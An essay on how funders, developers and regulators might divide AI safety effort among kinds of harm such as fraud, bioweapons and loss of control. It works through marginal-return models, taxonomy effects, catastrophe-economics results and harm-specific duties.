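# Dividing AI safety effort among kinds of AI harm

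## The choice and the terms needed to discuss it

AI safety is the work of reducing the harm that artificial intelligence systems do or might do. It includes research, testing models before and after release, security, and writing and enforcing rules. Some of these harms, such as deepfake fraud and discriminatory decisions, already hurt people every day. A biological weapon built with a model's help could be far worse, but its likelihood is much harder to estimate. Money and skilled people are limited, so someone has to decide how much effort each kind of harm gets.

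Suppose a charitable foundation can pay for ten more evaluators, people who test what AI models can do and how they behave. The evaluators could test whether a model gives real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, or how well it writes scam messages or imitates a familiar voice. They could also look for early signs of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it and they cannot correct it. One board member wants all ten to work on biology, because a pandemic could kill millions while a scam costs somebody their savings. Another replies that people who lose their savings also have a claim to protection, which a larger danger elsewhere does not remove. They disagree partly about facts and partly about what a funder owes to whom, and the two disagreements are easy to confuse.

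### What is scarce, and who divides it

AI safety work needs several scarce resources besides money. A foundation can increase a grant within a week, but it cannot train a virologist to test language models that quickly. Computing power limits how many tests anyone can run on a large model. Evaluation time is short when a developer gives outside testers only a few weeks with a new model before release. Political attention is scarce in a looser sense, since a minister who spends a month on one harm has less time for others. None of these resources can be freely exchanged for another, so a plan that stays within its budget can still fail because two teams need the same three specialists.

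No single authority divides AI safety effort. Funders choose among grants, developers assign safety staff and computing power, and public bodies choose what to inspect and regulate. Individual researchers choose what to work on, which limits everyone else, since funders cannot fund work that nobody wants to do. They all agree that they have to choose. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites guidance from the US standards agency NIST that organisations must triage, because resources are finite and risks vary in severity.

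### Two ways to answer

The opportunity cost of an assignment is the harm that the same people would have averted in their best alternative assignment. If the ten evaluators work on fraud and their best alternative is biology, the opportunity cost is the harm they would have averted by working on biology.

To compare the two assignments, the foundation needs to know the marginal return in each, which is the harm that the next unit of effort would avert. This is different from the size of the danger. Suppose forty people already test models for help with biological weapons and nobody tests for a new type of scam. The forty-first biology evaluator may repeat tests that colleagues have run, while the first fraud evaluator finds gaps on the first day. Returns are diminishing when each further unit of effort averts less harm than the one before. This pattern is plausible wherever people do the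 most useful work first, but it does not always hold. Some work achieves nothing until a team has built a laboratory or a method, so the early units of effort avert less harm than the later ones.

A common rule of thumb, allocating effort in proportion to expected harm, overlooks the difference between danger and marginal return. Saeri and colleagues describe ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, as advising organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and then allocate effort in this way. Imagine that the foundation expects nine times as much harm from loss of control as from fraud. Under this rule, it would assign nine evaluators to loss of control and one to fraud. If nobody yet knows a test that would lower the danger of losing control, those nine avert no harm. If each of them would avert more harm than a fraud evaluator could, all ten should work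 on loss of control. The foundation cannot tell which case it is in from expected harm alone.

A welfare-maximising budget divides one pool of resources to avert the most total harm, regardless of kind. It might spend everything on one kind of harm, or spread the money widely if returns fall quickly. It needs a common measure so that lost privacy, for example, can be weighed against a death. Saeri and colleagues faced this problem when they built a single severity scale for ten areas of harm, from physical injury to damage to democratic norms. They concede that the same level may not represent equal severity in every area.

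The second board member has a different idea in mind, which we can call a "domain-bounded duty". This is an obligation to reduce one kind of harm that remains even when effort elsewhere would avert more. A bank seems to have such a duty to protect its customers from fraud. Few people would accept the bank closing its fraud department and sending the money to pandemic preparedness, even if doing so would avert more harm. Such a duty can be small, and it does not require dividing effort equally among kinds of harm. A foundation could accept a duty to fraud victims, meet it with one of its ten evaluators, and assign the other nine wherever they would avert the most harm.

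### What counts as one kind of harm

Both answers refer to kinds of harm, so a planner needs a list of them. A harm domain is a class of AI harm that a planner treats as a single unit. The best-known list is the AI Risk Repository from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected 1,725 descriptions of risk from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted those that were specific enough into seven domains and 24 narrower risks. One aim was to reveal uneven effort. In ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, team member Neil Thompson gives the example of everyone concentrating on one type of risk while overlooking others of similar importance.

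The table lists the domains and their risks, with shortened names. The last two columns split an imaginary budget of $168 million, which is divisible by both seven and 24, under two rules that each sound like equal treatment.

| Domain | Risks in it | Equal share per domain ($m) | Equal share per risk ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 24 | 21 |
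| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems | 24 | 14 |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality | 24 | 14 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation | 24 | 21 |
| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency | 24 | 14 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive races; governance failure; environmental harm | 24 | 42 |
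| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks | 24 | 42 |

When the planner moves from the first rule to the second, privacy and security loses $10 million and AI system safety gains $18 million, even though the harms are the same. The choice of rule also changes the funding for single risks. If each domain splits its $24 million evenly among its risks, loss of privacy gets $12 million and "AI pursuing its own goals", the entry closest to loss of control, gets $4 million. With equal shares per risk, both get $7 million.

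The list of risks also changes. Slattery and colleagues began with an earlier scheme of six areas, written for language models, and found that AI system safety risks were among those that most often failed to fit. A funder who split money equally among those six areas might have had no category for work on loss of control. According to *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the team later added multi-agent risks, which arise when many AI systems interact. If every risk gets an equal share, adding this 24th risk raises funding for the AI system safety domain from about $36.5 million to $42 million and reduces funding for the other domains by the same total.

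A given piece of work may also fit more than one category. Biological weapons share an entry with cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, but they also come under "dangerous capabilities", in a different domain. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge such overlaps and file each risk under the single most relevant heading. That is sensible for a catalogue, but in a budget with fixed shares, the filing decision determines whether the foundation's biology evaluators compete for money with work on fraud or with work on loss of control.

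Other organisations draw quite different lines. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's approach to severe harm from artificial general intelligence, which they take to mean systems that match or exceed the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They group harms by the sort of remedy each calls for:

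- misuse, where a user intends harm;
- misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent;
- mistakes, where the system does not know that its output will cause harm;
- structural risks, where harm comes from the interaction of many parties and no single one is at fault.

Biological weapons and fraud both fall under misuse here, and loss of control falls mostly under misalignment. If the four areas received equal shares, misalignment would get $42 million, compared with the $4 million or $7 million that its nearest MIT counterpart got above. Shah and colleagues do not propose equal shares, and they warn that their areas overlap and are not exhaustive.

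People's choices, like the results of a crude formula, tend to change when the same options are grouped differently, which psychologists call partition dependence. *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) found this effect when people divided money among beneficiaries. *Developmental change in partition dependent resource allocation behavior* (Williams, Zax and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which graduate students divided limited financial aid among families by income. Families with incomes up to $75,000 received 96% of the aid when they were split into several brackets and 48% when they were grouped into one. One explanation is that people start from an even split across the groups they see and then adjust too little for need.

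The effect does not always appear. Williams and colleagues asked 80 adults to each share 12 food tokens fairly among four zoo animals, two in boxes of their own and two sharing a third box. If the boxes had swayed them, the adults would have put clearly more than six tokens in the two single-animal boxes. They put in 6.16 on average, a difference from six that chance could explain. The researchers thought the adults might have easily seen that equal food per animal meant unequal food per box. So they repeated the task with a second group of adults and five tokens, which cannot be split equally among four animals or three boxes, and again found no effect of the boxes. It is unclear whether a board dividing money among AI harms would behave like these adults or like the students with the income brackets. None of these experiments involved AI budgets, and clear criteria or expertise may weaken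 the effect.

Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations use their taxonomy to help allocate resources. It works well for this as a checklist against omissions, but it contains no estimates of likelihood, severity or interaction between risks, so it provides no basis for equal shares or any other split. Anyone who proposes a share for each domain must also justify where one domain ends and the next begins. A welfare-maximising budget avoids this problem in principle, because each additional dollar goes to the project that averts the most harm, whatever its domain. In practice, planners estimate returns for whole domains, and an average over "cyberattacks and weapons" can hide an excellent project in biology.

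### How much, how divided, and by whom

Arguments about priorities often conflate how much total effort to spend on safety, how to divide it, and who should do the work. A critic can say that a company spends too little on safety without taking a position on how it should divide that spending. Someone who thinks fraud deserves more evaluators may want a larger total, with nothing taken from biology. A larger total eases the conflict between the two areas, but the company must still decide where to assign the next evaluator.

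Most of the confusion is about responsibility. Saeri and colleagues divide it into obligation (how far an actor should take the lead on a risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (how far it contributes to the harm). Different parties can have each of these. In a voice-cloning scam, the company that built the voice model contributed to the harm, the bank may be best able to stop the payment, and a consumer regulator may have the legal obligation to act. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, covers a wider range of roles, including developers of general-purpose AI, firms that supply computing power, users, and people whom AI decisions affect indirectly.

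So a harm can be grave without being one that a particular actor should work on. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan partly because these risks often call for new norms or institutions, so an AI developer is badly placed to address them. That reason concerns who can act, not how much structural risks matter. The answers also affect each other. If banks already spend heavily against scams, that probably lowers the foundation's marginal return on fraud, and its ten evaluators may do more good elsewhere even though fraud matters just as much.

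### What evidence could settle

The most useful evidence would be a direct measurement of how much harm a given amount of work averts. For fraud, researchers could in principle get this by comparing the losses of bank customers who have a new safeguard with those of similar customers who lack it. For a catastrophe that has not happened, there are no losses to compare, so researchers have to use an indirect measure, such as how much a model helps volunteers with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. They then have to judge how far success on the stand-in carries over to the real danger.

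Records of past harm have a similar limit. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, automatically sorts its entries by MIT domain. These counts can show which harms have occurred and been noticed, and perhaps which are growing. But we would expect a low count for a rare catastrophe whether the danger is small or large.

Expert surveys can cover harms that have no track record, and they show what informed people believe about the questions asked. The 272 experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed judged who should address each risk and how severe it would be, both under present practice and if governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts against AI risks in general. The survey had no questions about which measures would work or how much a given amount of effort on one risk would achieve, which is what a marginal return depends on. Theoretical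 models can at least show which division follows from a given set of assumptions about returns, and which assumption the result depends on.

Experiments can test a claim often made in public debate, that talk of catastrophe draws concern away from present harms. Randomly assigning readers to different articles can show how the articles affect what readers say afterwards, but it doesn't directly show what parliaments and foundations do. Evidence of what institutions do comes from budgets, company policies and laws. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, for instance, has used a language model to rate a collection of AI governance documents against the MIT risks, which gives a rough measure of political attention on paper. Spending records come closer to measuring actual effort, but if a funder spends only a small share on one kind of harm, that may reflect neglect or a sound belief that somebody else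 is paying for the work.

It is a moral question whether a funder has a duty to fraud victims that holds even when another danger is greater. The board can use measurements to learn how much more harm would occur elsewhere if it kept that duty, but it still needs an argument for accepting or rejecting the duty.

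## Theory: one budget spent where it averts most harm

Suppose the foundation's board sets aside what it owes to whom and asks only how to avert the most harm. It can start from any division of its staff and look for an improvement. If the last team in one domain averts 2 units of harm and would avert 3 in another, moving it averts 1 more unit. With diminishing returns, each move narrows the gap, because the marginal return rises in the domain that loses a team and falls in the domain that gains one. Moves stop helping when the marginal return is the same in every domain with any teams. A domain ends up with none if even its first team would avert less than that common figure.

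### A worked example

In this invented example, a planner has 49 teams to divide among domains A, B and C. In A, x teams avert 6√x units of harm; in B they avert 3√x, and in C 2√x. Returns diminish in each domain, since four times as many teams avert only twice as much harm.

The marginal return is the slope of each curve: 3/√x in A, 1.5/√x in B and 1/√x in C. For the slopes to be equal, A must have four times as many teams as B and nine times as many as C. With 49 teams in all, 36 go to A, 9 to B and 4 to C. They avert 36, 9 and 4 units of harm respectively, 49 in total. An equal split averts 44.5 units, and putting every team in A averts 42.

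At the best split, the slope is 0.5 in all three domains, so a fiftieth team would avert about half a unit wherever it went. Economists call this figure the shadow price of the limit on teams. The first team in A averts only three times as much as the first team in C, yet A gets nine times as many teams. C gets four because its first few teams each avert more than a 37th team in A would.

Most funders control only part of the total, so they should not divide their own share in these proportions. If other funders have already placed 40 teams in A and four in B, a foundation with the last five does best by adding two to B and three to C, assuming the others don't move their teams. If they leave C because the foundation has arrived, its real contribution is whatever they do with the freed teams, which it has to guess before deciding.

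### When concentration beats spreading

In the next version of the model, each domain uses up ten teams on setup, such as building a laboratory, before work in it averts any harm. The table shows the most harm the 49 teams can avert, depending on which domains they enter.

| Domains entered | No entry cost | Entry cost of 10 teams each |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 42.0 | 37.5 |
| A and B | 47.0 | 36.1 |
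| A, B and C | 49.0 | 30.5 |

The ranking reverses because entering all three domains uses up 30 teams and leaves 19 to do useful work, while entering A alone leaves 39. The 20 extra teams more than make up for the diminishing returns from concentrating on A.

The best division between A and B puts about 33 teams in A and 16 in B, where the marginal return in each is about 0.62. Moving one team either way makes things worse, but moving all 16 out of B makes things better. A planner who looked only at marginal returns could miss this. Equal marginal returns identify the best split among the domains a planner has entered, but the planner must still compare the totals for different sets of domains.

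Whether a domain is worth entering depends on its entry cost relative to the budget. With 49 teams, C is not worth entering once the entry cost exceeds about 3.4 teams per domain, and neither is B above about 8.2. If the entry cost stays at ten teams and the budget grows, B becomes worth entering above 60 teams and C from 143. So a small foundation might reasonably specialise where a government should not. The choice also depends on what other funders have built. If one has already built the laboratory in B, our planner can avert 41.9 units by working in both A and B, more than by working in A alone.

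### Why uncertainty about facts is not enough

Uncertainty about which harm will matter most does not by itself justify spreading for a planner who maximises expected benefit, although people often defend spreading on that ground. Suppose the planner is unsure whether work in A is very effective or useless, so that x teams avert either 12√x units or nothing, with equal probability. The expected figure is 6√x, as before. Every expected total stays the same, so the best split is still 36, 9 and 4 without entry costs and A alone with them, even though a planner who puts everything in A now has an even chance of averting nothing.

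Many people would hesitate at that because they are averse to risk or doubt the moral assumptions. Those are separate issues, and they don't change the expected benefit of concentrating.

Even an aversion to risk does not always favour spreading the budget. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026), a theoretical paper on public risk, cites Ralph Keeney's 1980 proof that when risks are independent and the protective budget is fixed, making individual risks more equal increases the risk to the group as a whole. Suppose two buildings will collapse without protection, and a planner has enough resources to secure one completely or to give each a 50% chance of standing. The expected number of collapses is one either way, but splitting the resources leaves a one-in-four chance that both buildings fall, so a planner who most fears losing both should secure one.

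One good factual reason to try several domains is to learn what returns they offer. A small project in B may show that B's returns are far higher than anyone thought, and the planner can then move staff there. This justifies the project only if the result could change a later decision, and only if the project uses no more resources than that change is worth.

### Why large risks cannot be judged one at a time

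In the example, the planner has a fixed number of teams and the benefits add up. But governments raise their budgets by taking money that people would otherwise spend, and if they take enough, everyone becomes noticeably poorer. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) covers the case where a society faces several catastrophes at once. Martin and Pindyck had pandemics, nuclear terrorism and climate change in mind, so applying their argument to AI is an extension.

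Martin and Pindyck's simplest case has two periods. People consume 1 unit now and would consume 1 unit later, but two catastrophes will each halve later consumption unless averted. If society does nothing, later consumption falls to a quarter of a unit. Welfare in each period is minus one divided by consumption, so a given loss reduces welfare more when people are poor. Doing nothing gives total welfare of −1 − 4 = −5.

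Averting either catastrophe costs 35% of consumption in both periods. Society would pay up to 40% to avert one, so each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. Averting one raises welfare to −4.62. Averting both raises it only to −4.73, which is better than doing nothing but worse than averting only one. Paying for the first project leaves society poorer, and it would then pay only 33% of its remaining consumption for the second.

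The general version of the model has catastrophes that arrive at random and can recur. Martin and Pindyck summarise its mechanism as "benefits add, costs multiply". They express the benefit B and the cost K of each project in terms of welfare, and society should choose the set of projects with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of the (1 + K)s).

Because of this, dealing with the most important catastrophe first can be the wrong strategy. In one of their examples, averting the first catastrophe has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, and averting each of two others has a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25. Averting only the first scores 1.33, which is better than averting only one of the others. Averting all three scores 1.37, but the best choice is to avert only the two smaller ones, which scores 1.41.

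There is also an opposite effect. Under the usual assumptions about risk aversion, other dangers make averting each catastrophe more valuable, because they leave people poorer and less able to absorb another loss. In the two-period case, society would pay 33% to avert a catastrophe if it were the only one coming, and 40% if a second were coming too.

Martin and Pindyck also apply the model to seven catastrophes, none of them involving AI, using numbers they describe as rough. Which catastrophes society should avert depends on the level of risk aversion, which policymakers have to choose. At moderate risk aversion, society should avert five and leave out climate catastrophe and earthquakes. At higher risk aversion, it should avert climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes, although averting each of those three would be worth the cost in isolation.

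The rule of equal marginal returns still applies in a modified form. When society can reduce each danger by degrees, the ratio of marginal benefit to marginal cost should be the same for every danger it partly averts. But the ratio a project has to reach depends on everything else society is doing, so nobody can calculate it for one danger alone.

If all the projects together are small relative to the economy, this effect is negligible and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works, as it would for a foundation hiring ten evaluators. A government considering several AI programmes that each cost a few per cent of national income would need to take the effect into account.

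### How large the total should be

Spending on that scale is what Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds reasonable. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines a typical person who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The best share of income to spend, relative to the share consumed, is the product of three numbers:

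- the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%;
- the size of the risk that remains;
- the value of a person's remaining life, in years of consumption.

Jones's cautious figures are 0.01, 1% and 180, which give 1.8%. The 180 comes from dividing the $10 million that US agencies typically use as the value of a life by annual consumption of about $56,000.

The full model also needs an assumption about how well spending works. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% if nobody does anything, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's national income would remove half of that removable part, with diminishing returns. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Optimal spending falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is half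 as large, or to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline figure to 29.5%.

Since nobody knows these inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that could be removed ranged from none to all. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in about 33%, mostly where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026).

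The best amount for a government to spend may differ from the average of the 10 million answers, because each simulation finds the best spending for someone who knows the true inputs, and a government has to choose one figure without knowing them. The ranges are also Jones's assumptions. We have no data on how spending a year's national income would change the risk of extinction from AI, and the model doesn't account for whether enough skilled people exist to use the money. The model does show that a 1% risk to people alive today can justify very large spending if the spending is even moderately effective.

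Jones's model does not show how to divide the money among AI harms. Jones mentions two dangers, a person who uses AI to design a deadly virus and a superintelligent system that turns on humanity, but the model combines them into one risk with one response to spending. Suppose that loss of control accounts for 0.8 percentage points of the 1% risk and biological misuse for 0.2. If money could remove a tenth of the loss-of-control risk and four-fifths of the biological risk, the removable parts would be 0.08 and 0.16 points. If each dollar removed the same fraction of either part, the first dollar should go to biology, although loss of control is four times as large a danger. Jones's total is compatible with this division or its reverse. The calculation does not include fraud or discrimination.

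### Unknown returns

The planner in the worked example knows all three return curves, but a real planner has to guess them. If the guesses are bad, the split looks exact but only reflects somebody's hunch. This is probably the most serious practical objection to a welfare-maximising budget, and researchers have been trying to answer it for over a decade.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) is an early attempt to work out how to divide effort among existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. It argues that, other things being equal, we should favour risks that might arrive early. Later risks will probably attract more people in time, and because returns diminish, an extra person working on them today adds less. The paper's online summary applies this argument to AI and concludes that we may be investing too little in scenarios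 where advanced AI comes soon, even if they are unlikely, because there will be no time to address them later.

Other work dealt more directly with marginal returns. Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* describes a grant of $119,670 to Cotton-Barratt for a model of what extra resources in AI safety would achieve. The plan was to estimate the model's inputs from existing research, historical predictions and expert judgement. A later model, *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, assumes that a single funder controls all the money and calculates how much to spend each year on research and on influence to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence goes well. Both models concern advanced AI, and they compare dates, technical scenarios or types of work rather than kinds of harm. Yet Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*,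 which introduces an interview with Cotton-Barratt, lists privacy and algorithmic bias alongside existential risk among the concerns that compete for limited money and researchers.

Cotton-Barratt also argued that when a problem's difficulty is unknown, the expected benefit of working on it should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested. If a problem will take somewhere between 1 and 100 teams to solve, and each doubling of the number of teams is equally likely to be the one that succeeds, then ten teams have a 50% chance of solving it, and it takes another 90 to reach certainty. So even a problem with an all-or-nothing solution can have smoothly diminishing expected returns. Cotton-Barratt proposed a similar "law of logarithmic returns" for whole fields that contain many problems, over a reasonable range of resources.

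If returns are logarithmic, the marginal return in each domain is a constant for that domain divided by the number of teams working on it, so the best split gives each domain teams in proportion to its constant. If doubling the effort also removes the same fraction of expected harm in every domain, the constants are proportional to expected harm, and the common rule of allocating effort in proportion to expected harm is right. But that fraction is probably not the same for harms as different as fraud and loss of control.

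A planner can also be wrong about the curves and still avert almost as much harm. If the planner in our example wrongly assumed logarithmic returns with constants of 6, 3 and 2, the split would be about 27, 13 and 9, which averts 48 units, one fewer than the best split.

A mistake about entry costs is worse. Suppose the planner thinks there is a 50% chance that every domain has an entry cost of ten teams and a 50% chance that none does. The three-way split of 36, 9 and 4 averts 49 units of harm without entry costs but only 30.6 with them, because the teams in B and C then achieve nothing. Its average is 39.8, about the same as the 39.7 from putting everyone in A. A better plan, with 34 teams in A, 14 in B and one in C, averts 48.2 units without entry costs and 35.4 with them, for an average of 41.8. This is the best plan for a planner who does not know which case holds, although it is not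 the best in either case. The planner spreads the teams because doing so averts more harm on average, and this reasoning does not assume any preference for caution.

When even the probabilities are unclear, a planner can look for a rule that never does very badly. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, does this for an AI developer that divides computing power among safety research, capability research and customers, with loss of control as the only danger. For each fixed rule, Gan finds the largest gap between its result and the best result available to someone who knew how safety research works, then chooses the rule with the smallest such gap. In the cases tested, committing to a fixed rule in advance sacrifices little, except when safety research also makes AI more capable. These results come from simulations of a scenario, but the exception matters because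 work that speeds up a danger could have a negative return, which averaging over plausible positive curves would miss.

The best reply to the objection is that a planner can do reasonably well with rough curves, as long as the possibilities considered include the bad ones. This reply doesn't help much when experts disagree about whether a type of work does any good at all.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

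Maximising expected benefit seems to send the whole budget to whichever domain is claimed to have the largest stakes. Suppose somebody adds a domain D to the example, in which each team has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10 quadrillion future lives. Each team would then save 10,000 lives in expectation. If a unit of harm is one life, the first team in A averts only 6 units, so all 49 teams should go to D. Even if the claimed probability is a thousand times too high, each team in D still averts 10 units, and all 49 should still go there.

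One reply is that the large number also has to be defended, because it depends on humanity having an enormous future if it survives this danger. If there is a 10% chance of extinction in every later century, humanity can expect to survive about nine more centuries, which is far too short for 10 quadrillion people to live. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends an existing model to vary such assumptions, including how the risk changes over time, how long the effects of our work last and how the value of the future grows. The aim is to find out when reducing existential risk should be a global priority in expectation.

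The number also depends on a moral theory. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) examines how much welfare the present generation should give up to avoid an existential catastrophe. On a view that adds up everyone's welfare above some threshold, this amount grows in proportion to the number of future people. On a view based on average welfare, it can be almost independent of that number if future people would vastly outnumber everyone else. But if there is a still larger population that our choice doesn't affect, the amount is proportional to the number of future people on the average view too, so switching to averages doesn't reliably remove this dependence.

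Ignoring any probability below some cutoff is also a problematic fix, because the result depends on how finely we describe a danger. A one-in-a-thousand danger might consist of a thousand routes to disaster, each with a chance of one in a million. A cutoff between those figures would count the danger as a whole but ignore every route. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses a physics experiment that some feared could destroy the Earth. It argues that weighing costs and benefits might justify running the experiment despite a very small risk, but could not show that the risk is negligible.

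For AI, the most convincing reply is that the argument may not depend on tiny probabilities or vast future populations. Jones starts from a 1% risk and counts only people alive today. A single funder's effect on that risk could still be minute. If ten evaluators reduced a 1% risk of human extinction by a millionth of its size, they would save 80 lives in expectation, out of about 8 billion. This would be a small change in a substantial risk, and we accept such reasoning for vaccines and road safety, although there we can check the results against many past cases.

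This reply does not protect a budget from a badly supported estimate. If someone multiplies the number of lives at stake by a thousand without new evidence, a planner can reasonably think the work less likely to save those lives, but may not think it a thousand times less likely. A planner who maximises expected benefit must then either follow the estimate or adopt a further principle that limits how much of the budget can depend on one argument.

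### Harms that resist a common unit

The example counts every harm in the same units. Real harms include deaths, stolen savings, lost privacy and unfair treatment, and even the severity scale of Saeri and colleagues could not make these fully comparable.

Economists do make such conversions. Martin and Pindyck assume that a life is worth six times lifetime consumption, and so treat a given probability of death as at least five times as bad as losing the same fraction of consumption. This helps to compare a pandemic with a recession, but it gives no obvious price for being wrongly refused a job. Methods based on what people would pay also have a problem because poor people can pay less to avoid the same harm.

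The usual defence of exchange rates is that they are unavoidable, because every division of effort implies one. Suppose the board puts 23 teams in A, 6 in B and 20 in C. The last team in C averts a little over a third as much harm as the last team in A. If the board believes it is averting as much harm as it can, it must think a unit of harm in C is about 2.8 times as bad as a unit in A. Stating that rate would at least let others challenge it.

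The planner can also test how much the rate matters by doubling the weight on harm in C. Without entry costs, the best split changes from 36, 9 and 4 teams to about 29, 7 and 13, but a planner who used either split when the other weight was correct would lose only about 3% of the benefit. With entry costs of ten teams, doubling the weight takes C from no teams to about 19, with the other 30 in A. When a weight that nobody can confidently defend determines whether a domain gets any work, the planner should report the results under both weights instead of a single best split.

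We cannot tell from implied exchange rates why the board has those 20 teams in C. It may think that harm there is worse than it looks. Or it may be meeting a duty to the people in C that is specific to that domain, in which case it would be wrong to read the figure of 2.8 as its reason.

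## Theory: duties that belong to one kind of harm

A board that keeps 20 teams in domain C because it has a duty to the people there must explain where that duty comes from. The board might have caused the harm, or have a job or legal mandate to prevent it. It might be responding to particular people in danger, or trying to be fair to a group that would otherwise get little. These duties apply to different organisations and justify different amounts of effort. Most of the arguments for them come from health care and public safety, so using them for AI extends them beyond their original fields.

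### Having caused the harm

A factory that leaks solvent into a town's water cannot make up for it by buying malaria nets for people abroad, even if the nets save more lives than the solvent takes. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished between treating rights as goals and treating them as side constraints, which helps explain why. If rights are goals, we should do whatever leaves the fewest violations overall. Side constraints limit what we may do to each person, so we may not commit one violation here even to prevent two elsewhere.

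This duty applies to AI developers and the firms that build products on their models. If criminals use a company's voice-cloning tool to rob pensioners, the company has contributed to the losses and owes those pensioners protection. A foundation that has never built or funded such a tool has no such duty. A regulator has one only indirectly, because its role is to make companies deal with the harm they cause.

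The size of the duty depends on how much of the harm the company contributes. A company whose tool accounts for 2% of voice scams has no duty to work on the other 98%. Protecting people from that 2% may still be expensive, but the money does not have to come out of a fixed safety budget. It is a cost of selling the tool, like the filters on a factory chimney, and a company that cannot afford it can withdraw the tool.

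Duties tied to one kind of harm are harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because it may contribute to harm in nearly every domain. A developer whose model might help both a fraudster and someone building a biological weapon has duties in both areas. Having caused harm doesn't determine which duty comes first, so the developer has to set priorities, and it can reasonably do so by likelihood and severity. But it cannot cancel what it owes to the people its product hurts by doing more good for others. Unlike a donor, a developer that cannot meet all its duties at once can delay a release or restrict what the model does.

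Ranking safety measures by cost per life saved leaves out who caused the harm, as an example from environmental law shows. Tammy Tengs and John Graham, two American policy researchers, studied the cheapest ways to save lives in the United States. According to Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, the only large opportunity they identified among measures against toxic substances was to reduce radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Heinzerling, a law professor, objects that following the ranking would require the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to give up controlling polluters and help householders seal their basements instead. Tengs replied that the research had never recommended this. Even so, the ranking doesn't account for the fact that people caused the pollution, while radon occurs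 naturally.

### A role or a legal mandate

A fire brigade has a duty to put out fires it did not start, because it has accepted that job and other people rely on it. Regulators are usually in the same position. Hahn and Tetlock explain that an American federal regulation typically follows from an act of Congress, such as one requiring the Department of Transportation to regulate the fuel economy of light trucks. An official who spent that department's money on vaccines because they save more lives would be making a decision that belongs to Congress.

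A regulator's mandate may still allow it to weigh benefits against costs. Graham notes in *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics* that some laws forbid this, but that most don't address it. Where the law doesn't address it, a regulator can choose the measures that avert the most harm within its domain.

This ground applies to regulators and to people hired for a particular purpose, such as an evaluator employed by a government institute to test models for help with cyberattacks. It hardly applies to independent donors, although a foundation that has accepted a gift for fraud victims must spend it on them. A mandate can take up all of an agency's effort, but it does not determine how large the agency should be. A consumer regulator may have to spend its whole budget on fraud and similar harms, but the parliament that funds it can still give more money to biosecurity.

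A mandate may divide effort badly. Legislators often respond to lobbying or to the last scandal, and a law written before voice cloning may send inspectors to the wrong place. Officials still have a good reason not to redirect effort on their own, because other people plan around mandates. If the consumer regulator quietly moves its fraud staff to biosecurity, nobody else knows there is a gap to fill, and victims have no one to complain to. This reliance does not show that the mandate was right in the first place, and a regulator that thinks its mandate is wasteful can ask the legislature to change it.

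### Identifiable people in danger

The bioethicist A. R. Jonsen coined the term "rule of rescue" in 1986 for the sense that we must save an identifiable person in immediate danger, even if the money could save more people elsewhere. When a child falls down a well, for example, rescuers start digging without calculating the cost per year of life saved. In a typical case, the emergency is of a rare kind, and a known person will die within days without help but recover fully with it. The feeling weakens when some of these features are missing. Several people will almost certainly die on the roads tomorrow, though no one knows who, and transport departments compare costs and benefits before they put up a crash barrier.

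Some defenders of the rule appeal to sympathy. Bernard Williams argued that a person who stops to work out whether morality permits saving a loved one has had "one thought too many". Others believe we owe a duty directly to the person in danger, or that refusing to help would damage something valuable in how people treat each other.

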